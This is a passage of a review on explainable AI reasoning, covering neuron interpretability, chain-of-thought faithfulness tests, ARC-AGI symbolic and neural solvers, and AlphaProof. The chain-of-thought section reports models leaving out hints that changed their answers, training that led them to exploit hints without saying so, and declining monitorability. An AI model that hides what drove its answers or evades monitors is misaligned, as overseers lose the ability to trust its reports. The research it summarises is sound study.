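*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, considers both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Across the paper's samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

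They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers concluded that facts are spread across neurons but still readable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that descriptions using neurons can be as sparse as those using autoencoders. If so, researchers may not need an autoencoder, a second network that introduces its own errors.

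Readable-looking neurons are not enough to establish this. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics made a dead salmon appear to respond to social situations. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

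*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested whether descriptions written by AI agents for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predict what the neurons do. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is easier than telling them from similar passages. Simulating a neuron's strong activity from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. So the descriptions contain real information but leave out some of what matters.

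### From single neurons to a chain of reasoning

A system could have a clear description for every neuron and still be very hard to follow, because each answer uses so many of them. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied with only a 2.9% rise in prediction loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous group, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons.

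| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At 286,000 neurons per token (a word or part of a word), an answer of 1,000 tokens involves 286 million neuron activations. Nobody could read them all, even if each had a perfect description. A useful explanation would have to group them into far fewer steps, and somebody would have to show that the grouping was faithful to the model's computation. The neuron studies provide better parts for such an explanation, but they have not produced one for a long argument.

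Tracing how neurons work together is slow. In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits found for a prompt of only tens of words. The method used to find those circuits replaces neurons with learned features. Anthropic said it would have to improve its methods to handle the thousands of words in modern models' reasoning, though AI agents may now do some of the work faster.

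The connections between neurons may also be harder to understand than the neurons themselves. Each layer adds its results to a shared set of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects neurons to be free of superposition but thinks the residual stream compresses many overlapping features. If that is right, people could understand what two neurons do and still struggle to work out how one affects the other.

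The descriptions may also not hold in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that Goodfire's results depend on the texts used to obtain them, and asks for tests on nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. These cases matter for a reasoning system because a new problem may require combinations of neurons that ordinary text rarely activates.

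Neurons are already useful for narrower purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models, which doesn't require an account of a model's whole reasoning.

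### What small models can show about the frontier

A small model can disprove a general claim. For example, the sparse transformers show that a language model can learn a compact mechanism that people can understand and use to predict its mistakes. Small models can also show how a trade-off changes across the sizes tested, and suggest mechanisms to look for in larger models, as the bracket experiment did.

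The experiments by Gao and colleagues can't show how much performance a readable frontier model would lose. They measured ability by how well a model predicted Python code, and readability by the size of its circuits for 20 simple tasks. Neither measure covers solving research-level mathematics problems, which models this small can't do. A trade-off that looks mild on bracket matching could become severe on long proofs, though it could also become milder, since larger sparse networks did better on both measures.

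The neuron studies avoid part of this problem by examining larger models directly. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. These are ordinary networks, so reading their neurons doesn't reduce their performance. It is still unknown how much of their reasoning people could follow. Gao and colleagues think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, even a network made entirely of understandable parts would have no short, faithful explanation for its answers to the hardest problems.

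## Whether a language model's written reasoning explains its answers

The strongest language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. If this text, called a chain of thought, accurately described how a model reached its answer, high-performance explainable reasoning systems would largely exist already, and nobody would need to add symbolic rules or trace neurons to explain a model's answers.

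There is good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to affect its answers. A network usually has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next word. Writing down an intermediate result lets it use that result in later steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the text to a scratchpad in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). But notes that help a model reach an answer don't necessarily show why it gave that answer. Many researchers treat the text as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in small samples of papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

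Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which readable reasoning can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three. A model may settle on an answer first and then write reasons for it. It may need the extra calculation that writing allows, but write words that don't reflect that calculation. The exact wording may also carry information that a reader would miss. Researchers test for this by rewording the text and checking whether accuracy drops.

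### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Reasoning that omitted these hints tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged them, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

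Luck can make a model look unfaithful in this kind of test. METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 questions twice, without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second attempt had included a hint, an early version of Anthropic's test would have counted those switches as caused by the hint. Anthropic later corrected for random guessing, but METR doubts that the correction covers guesses between the two or three options a model hasn't ruled out.

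Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 runs. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
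| --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend on how the test is designed and marked. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young thinks the likely reasons are more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A different automatic marking method gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7% for the same 10,276 runs. The tests show that models often omit a hint that affected their answers, but they don't establish a reliable rate.

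People who see only the final answer learn even less. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Developers may nevertheless be reluctant to release the full chain of thought, partly because competitors could train their own models on it.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested subtler influences on 15 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. They asked about matters of opinion, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included evidence of the user's own views. When an answer matched those views, they checked whether the reasoning contained an explicit decision to tailor it. For all 15 models, this was less common when the model had to infer the user's views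 from raw material, such as emails, than when it received a summary. It was also less common for all 15, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the evidence came from a software tool instead of the user's message. Some answers may have matched by coincidence, which would make the reasoning look less faithful than it was. The tool result still matters because AI agents that look things up for themselves get much of their information that way.

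Researchers can also find unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. One method in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) is to ask a model opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. A model that answers yes to both, with different reasoning each time, is probably making up reasons for a yes. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

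*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that incompleteness explains some of the unfaithfulness in hint tests. Written reasoning can leave out the hint and still be right about everything it mentions. That defence helps if the omitted factor was minor, but in a hint test the omitted factor is the one that changed the answer.

### Cutting off or altering the text

Researchers can also test whether the text affects the answer at all. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that cut off chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The test used three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems, and kept only the cases in which written reasoning had helped. The final answer usually became stable at one particular sentence, which was on average nearer the middle of the text than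 the end. Google's Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13% to 23% of the text, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%. The models often went on to question and recheck their answers, but this had almost no effect on the result.

The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the point where the answer became stable, the model gave its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after that point. The answer therefore depended mostly on the earlier text. A reader can't easily tell where the answer became stable, because rechecking that doesn't affect the answer looks like real deliberation.

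In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the text with the internal activity of two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions that mainly required recall, they could read the final answer from the internal activity long before the text revealed it. On hard, multi-step science questions, they found more genuine reasoning in the text. The text changed direction almost only in responses where the internal activity also showed a large shift. This seems to conflict with the findings of Scalena and colleagues about empty rechecking, but a model could genuinely revise its answer early on and still produce empty rechecks after settling on one.

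Even if the written reasoning affects the answer, it may not do so in the way it describes. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) worked out which earlier steps each step logically needs, then measured which ones the model's predictions depended on. They counted any dependence on other steps as unfaithful. Unfaithfulness was associated with greater uncertainty in the model, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether its answers were correct, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the reasoning behind it is faithful.

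### Tasks that need written steps

The hints in Anthropic's original test were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. To find out whether this explained the omissions, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a made-up note from a software project that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To make guessing impractical, the researchers used hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. They also measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing out any steps.

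METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, and METR found only three of these in which a model plausibly failed both to show the main steps and to mention the clue. This standard is lenient, because a model that claims to have seen a calculation in a dream passes if it writes the calculation out. When METR required the models to mention the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. They nearly always wrote out the calculation but often didn't say where it came from.

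The written reasoning was informative even when it was unfaithful. METR had another model read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. This second model detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. However, METR had told the original models to use the clues, and this may have led them to mention the clues more often. The runs with and without clues also used different problems, which may have made the two groups of runs easier to tell apart.

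METR expects simpler influences to be much harder to see. For example, a model reviewing job applications could be influenced by an applicant's protected characteristics without mentioning them. This is a serious problem for explainable systems, since much of the demand for explanations comes from decisions such as hiring.

### How scale and training affect faithfulness

Size alone doesn't seem to make reasoning more or less faithful. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its written reasoning more than smaller and larger models from the same family. They treated this dependence as a sign of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* challenges that interpretation because a model that can already solve a problem depends less on its written reasoning, so greater ability can look like unfaithfulness. Young found almost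 no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints, and two 32-billion-parameter models differed by 25 percentage points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that explanations improved with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among proprietary models.

Training can have a larger effect. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and a model can earn rewards by exploiting a hint without saying so. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers used training that increased models' reliance on hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Developers could penalise unwanted content in the written reasoning, but Davies and Bearman warn that this pushes models to hide their intentions instead of changing their behaviour. However, Liu and colleagues developed training methods that improved faithfulness without making answers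 less accurate.

In late 2025, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitors' ability to detect a model's behaviour, even in the most advanced models of the time. Longer chains of thought generally made detection easier. A developer could therefore replace a large model that writes little with a smaller one that writes more, keeping similar ability while getting more informative text. The smaller model would need more computation in total, which is another drawback of making reasoning readable.

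### Reasoning outside the text

Newer models have less need to write out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman describe OpenAI's September 2026 report that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though the model's reasoning remained legible and informative. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

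*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured what Astra could do when told to answer immediately. It got 77% of competition mathematics problems right and 89% of a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 31% of sudoku puzzles. The researchers estimate that Astra can solve about half of the tasks that take a person between eight minutes and an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 tests. To get a usable estimate, the researchers had to add ten imaginary tests with longer tasks and assume that Astra would fail them all.

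Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question also raised the model's mathematics score by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no reasoning about the problem, so the improvement presumably came from extra internal calculation. Text can therefore help a model reason without describing any of that reasoning.

Press reports suggested that Astra uses a "looped transformer", a design that allows more internal reasoning before each word, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Some research models reason entirely in internal numbers instead of text. Nobody has confirmed that a leading commercial model does so, but Davies and Bearman note that developers may have a competitive reason to try, because reasoning in words slows a model down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", as TNW (2026) reported. METR's reassuring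 result applies only to problems that a model cannot solve without writing, and there are fewer of these as internal reasoning improves.

### What readers can use the text for

Written reasoning helps observers predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports tests in which AI models acted as the observers. Reading a model's explanations corrected between 11% and 36.5% of the observers' wrong predictions about its behaviour, but left most uncorrected. The conclusion was the same when the observers read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

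A model's written reasoning is most useful for long, hard problems, where the model probably needed it. A mathematician can search it for the step where an argument went wrong. They can also check each step themselves, as a proof checker does with a formal proof, and a valid argument remains valid even if the model found the answer some other way.

A refused loan is different, because the applicant wants to know why this system refused, not whether there is a good argument for refusing. A model might make that judgement in a single internal step and then write a sensible paragraph about income and debts. Existing tests can estimate how often a model leaves out an influence that researchers planted, but they can't show that a particular explanation is accurate because, as METR points out, researchers usually have no independent record of the model's internal reasoning.

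## Puzzle contests between symbolic, neural and mixed systems

A system can make its explanation faithful by writing it as a program and running that program to get the answer. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a good test of this approach because each has a hidden rule that fits in a short program. The researcher François Chollet introduced the first set in 2019 to measure how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. Symbolic, neural and mixed systems have since competed to solve the puzzles in contests run by the ARC Prize Foundation.

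### Finding a hidden rule

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented example, smaller than the real ones, with numbers for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1           Example 2           New grid
1 . .     . . .     . 3 .     . . .     5 . .
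. . 2  →  . . .     . . .  →  . . .     . 6 .  →  ?
. . .     1 . 2     4 . .     4 3 .     5 . .
```

Coloured cells fall to the bottom of their columns. In the answer, the two 5s are stacked in the left column and the 6 is next to the lower one. Two lines of Python are enough to state the rule, with 0 for an empty cell:

```
columns = [sorted(c, key=lambda v: v != 0) for c in zip(*grid)]
answer  = [list(row) for row in zip(*columns)]
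```

The first line moves the empty cells in each column to the top, and the second puts the grid back together. If a system gets its answer by running this program, the program is a completely faithful explanation of how the new grid became the answer. It is also short enough to follow, so the theorems about explanation length are no obstacle here.

Anyone can check the program against the examples, but passing that check doesn't prove the rule is right. "Move every coloured cell to the bottom row" also fits both examples, but fails on the new grid because the two 5s would land in the same cell.

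*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) explains why these puzzles are hard for both kinds of AI. No two puzzles have the same rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance, and two to six examples are too few for ordinary neural training. The rules use only ideas that nearly everybody has, such as movement and counting, and people take a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt. The second set, ARC-AGI-2, leaves out puzzles that a program could solve by trying every possibility, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a study found that people with no training could solve every puzzle in this set.

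### A solver without neural networks

Case and Danger built AlexNot, a solver with no neural network, to see how far symbolic methods could get alone. It looks for the program that best compresses the examples. In a simple version of this idea, the solver tries to minimise

$$\text{length of the program}+\text{length of the corrections it needs}.$$

In the falling-cells puzzle, the two finished example grids have 18 cells in total. Each cell has one of ten colours, which takes 3.3 bits to specify, so writing out both grids takes about 60 bits. Suppose the falling rule takes 15 bits in the solver's programming language and "leave the grid unchanged" takes 3 (both lengths are invented). The falling rule makes no mistakes, so its total is 15 bits. Leaving the grid unchanged gets six cells wrong, and each correction takes about 7.5 bits to specify the cell and its colour, for a total of 48. A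 program that stored both grids would need no corrections but would be at least 60 bits long. Compression therefore favours a rule that is both short and accurate.

AlexNot finds its programs by evolutionary search, repeatedly changing candidate programs and keeping the more promising ones. Hand-made pattern detectors, based on the same simple ideas as the puzzles, guide the search. AlexNot keeps many candidates and estimates how probable each one is, so it can also report other rules that might be right.

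AlexNot solved 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger describe this as on par with the top three scores in the 2025 contest, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. But the contest scores come from a private set, and anyone can study the public puzzles while building a solver.

A combination of AlexNot and NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's winning score was 24.03%, which suggests that AlexNot solved some puzzles that the network missed. The two scores probably come from different hidden puzzles, though, so the gap of 7.5 percentage points is only a rough measure of AlexNot's contribution.

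AlexNot used less than five minutes of the twelve hours allowed for the contest's 240 hidden puzzles. A longer search might find more solutions, but only if AlexNot's programming language can express the missing rules and the detectors guide the search towards them. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a demonstration that symbolic reasoning could make future systems cheaper and easier to verify, but they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

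### Language models that write programs

The top two systems in the 2025 contest were neural. NVIDIA, whose researchers built the winner, NVARC, describes it as a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. The runner-up, from the ARChitects team, was a language model that fills in a grid over repeated passes. Neither system has to produce a rule that people can read.

Compression doesn't guarantee readability either. CompressARC, which won a paper prize that year, also treats each puzzle as a compression problem, but its compressed description is a small neural network trained on that puzzle alone. ARC Prize reports that it scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

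Other developers had language models write the rules. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the company Poetiq has a model write code for each puzzle, then runs the code, checks it and fixes the errors. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* uses English instructions as rules instead of Python. A language model proposes 30 sets of instructions and revises the best ones, trying at most 40 per puzzle. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 29.4% for this method and 26.0% for a Python-based search inspired by the older program-finding system DreamCoder.

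English instructions are easier for most people to read than code, but they are less reliable as explanations. Python code runs the same way every time, while English has to be interpreted by a language model, and that interpretation is as opaque as the rest of the model's processing. For example, "Move the shape next to the wall" could mean touching the wall or one cell away, and a reader can tell which meaning the model used only from its answer.

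Scores rose sharply in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model work separately on a puzzle. Each copy writes and tests programs that transform the grid. A refiner then inspects the solutions and revises the candidate answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard in twelve hours, using four graphics processors and no internet access.

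The neural part of Frieder's system is the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which had 176 billion parameters before it was compressed to fit the contest hardware. The symbolic part is the programs and the tests that run them. AlexNot's low score fits the argument that readable programs are hard to find even when they exist, and Frieder's result suggests that an opaque model can make them much easier to find. But Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design and training, so the score doesn't show how much the programs contributed.

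The final results, announced on 4 December 2026, were higher still. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private set and that four teams passed the 85% target. Faisal credits the year's progress partly to symbolic reasoning but does not describe how Chen's system works. The winning score is therefore little evidence of whether the system's answers came from readable rules, but its code is open source, so researchers can check.

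Differences in puzzles and budgets make several of the main ARC-AGI-2 scores hard to compare:

| System | Puzzles | Limits | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNot | public evaluation set | 30 processor-seconds per puzzle | 13.33% |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | private contest set | contest limits | 24.03% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | contest leaderboard | contest limits | 31.53% |
| Frieder's agents | public contest leaderboard | contest limits | 87.22% |
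| Chen's system, 2026 winner | private contest set | contest limits | 91.25% |
| GPT-6.2, commercial model | Foundation's own tests | no contest limits | 95.8% |

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the contest limits at about $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents per puzzle. The comparison between the two winners is the fairest, since both ran offline on private puzzles under contest limits. Frieder's agents came within nine percentage points of GPT-6.2, but they were tested on different hidden sets of puzzles, and GPT-6.2 didn't have to fit on four small graphics processors.

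Some much smaller systems also write programs. *ARCANA* (2026) reports 32.5% accuracy under contest limits with 48 million parameters. Accuracy fell by 7.5% without the component that adapts the network to each puzzle, so the system still depends partly on neural learning during the test.

### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no instructions or stated goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

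The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and stores its history. The Foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its other harness, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table gives each model's best score with each harness, using figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's ARC Prize results table and Faisal.

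| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Foundation calls the reasoning that the adapter keeps "opaque", so the highest scores come from a setup that hides part of the model's memory from the people watching it. This doesn't prove that readable memory must perform worse, because the standard harness also discards information that a readable record could keep. The winning entry in the contest's paper track, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did, which the model can search with code.

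Memory had a large effect on an earlier model's score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high once the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its history. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced one-sixth as much output. Under the official harness, the model lost its plans after every action and had to work out the game again.

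Explicit programs can raise scores further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what had already happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way. Part of the gain may come from second attempts, because when a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the better result.

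A controlled experiment suggests that the programs contribute less. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of one agent on the 25 public games. The first described each game's rules in text. The second also had to keep an executable model of the game, and the third was also prompted to simplify that model. The fourth added a replay check, in which the agent runs its past actions through the model and compares every predicted screen with the recorded one. All four could write and run code at any time.

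With GPT-5.5, the text version beat the version that only had to maintain a program. The version with the replay check scored highest in every condition of the main study, sometimes narrowly, but used substantially more resources. A stronger language model or more reasoning effort often mattered more than the choice of version. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort completed every level even with the text version, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

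So the agent with the most thoroughly checked rules performed no worse, though it cost more to run. This is encouraging for explainable systems, but the evidence is limited. Rodionov ran each combination only once per game, and the public games are an easier demonstration set that came out before GPT-5.6 Sol. The controller also did not enforce the replay check or make sure that the agent's moves followed from its program, so an agent could write an accurate program and still choose a move for some other reason.

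In the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest, which ran on limited hardware, the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder's agents reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. The agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts.

Tufa Labs had also won a mid-year prize with The Duck, a system in which a small language model plays by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the second- and third-placed systems chose actions directly from images of the game. Tufa Labs found that its model played worse with hand-made tools, which fits Sutton's argument against building human insight into AI.

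### The rule, the search and the model

When several programs fit a puzzle's examples, which one the system chooses depends on how it searched for rules and on what generated them. The program that solves the puzzle doesn't show why the system chose it.

People can inspect AlexNot's rules, search and detectors. Each rule is a program, the search compares candidate rules by a stated measure, and the detectors that guide the search are ordinary code. Nobody would read every candidate, but the preference for compression broadly explains why the search chose one rule over another.

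In Frieder's system, people can read the programs, and a recorder keeps the exact text that the agents produced during the search. Like any chain of thought, that text may leave out what influenced the model. The reason the model proposed one program before another is encoded in billions of weights. The refiner can also revise candidate answers, so the submitted grid may not be the output of a saved program. In that case, the program does not faithfully explain the grid. A system built for explanation could avoid this by submitting only what its programs produce, though it might be less accurate.

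GPT-6 Astra often writes symbolic rules even when no harness requires it to. Kamradt reports for ARC Prize that the model expressed game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. These notes show what the model had apparently worked out. But unless software calculates the moves from them, the notes are evidence about the model's reasoning and have the same weaknesses as its other written reasoning.

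How much of the system needs explaining depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a language model writes a lending rule that refuses applicants from certain postcodes, and a bank's software applies exactly that rule. A refused applicant can read the rule and challenge its use of postcodes without knowing anything about the model's weights. An auditor who wants to know why the model produced this rule rather than an equally accurate one based on income would also need an explanation of the search and the model.

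Puzzles are also an unusually favourable case, because their designers choose rules that people can discover from a few examples. Case and Danger tried a version of AlexNot on noisy measurements from physics, the life sciences and business, and it recovered known differential equations. The approach can therefore work outside puzzles, but these were also problems where a short formula describes the data. There may be no comparably short rule for a diagnosis or a legal judgement.

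## Hybrid systems in mathematics and software

Hybrids have had their greatest successes in mathematics, where a program can check an entire argument. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a theorem is a statement in a formal language, and its proof is data that encodes every logical step from the axioms. A small core program, the kernel, verifies those steps. A neural network can suggest steps freely because the kernel rejects invalid ones, so a bad suggestion only wastes time.

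### How AlphaProof learns from a proof checker

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system Google DeepMind built to prove theorems in Lean. People usually write Lean proofs by applying tactics, which are small programs that change the list of known facts and remaining goals. In a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, one tactic adds "P and Q" to the known facts, and another uses it to prove "Q and P".

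AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters. It takes the current facts and goals as input, and outputs possible tactics and an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the tactics in Lean. If one works, Lean returns the new goals and the network generates tactics for those. The search spends most of its time on the branches the network rates as most promising.

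The system loses one point for each tactic it uses, so it learns to prefer short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, only the part that needs the most steps counts. A split into parts that need 3 and 7 more steps scores −7, while a split into 5 and 5 scores −5, although both need ten steps in total. This encourages the system to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

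AlphaProof's network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 examples of individual steps in human-written Lean proofs. This was far too little data to make it a strong prover, so a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these, and the attempts that Lean verified became new training data. Mistranslated problems did no harm because they were still valid problems to practise on. This stage took the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

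For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while working on the answer. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and learns from attempting them. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved on two tests, one of past olympiad problems (excluding geometry) and one of problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
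| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 chip-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computing in the last row as in the first, but its scores at most doubled. At its best, it solved 75.7% of the olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

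### From formal proofs to ordinary language

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the problems, including one that only five contestants solved.

Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, and each of its three solutions took two to three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. For problems that required finding an answer before proving it, a language model guessed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

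A year later, language models did better without a formal language. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35, enough for gold, reading the problems and writing its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The paper by Hubert and colleagues, published that November, still describes the olympiad as out of reach for language models. In July 2026, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores.

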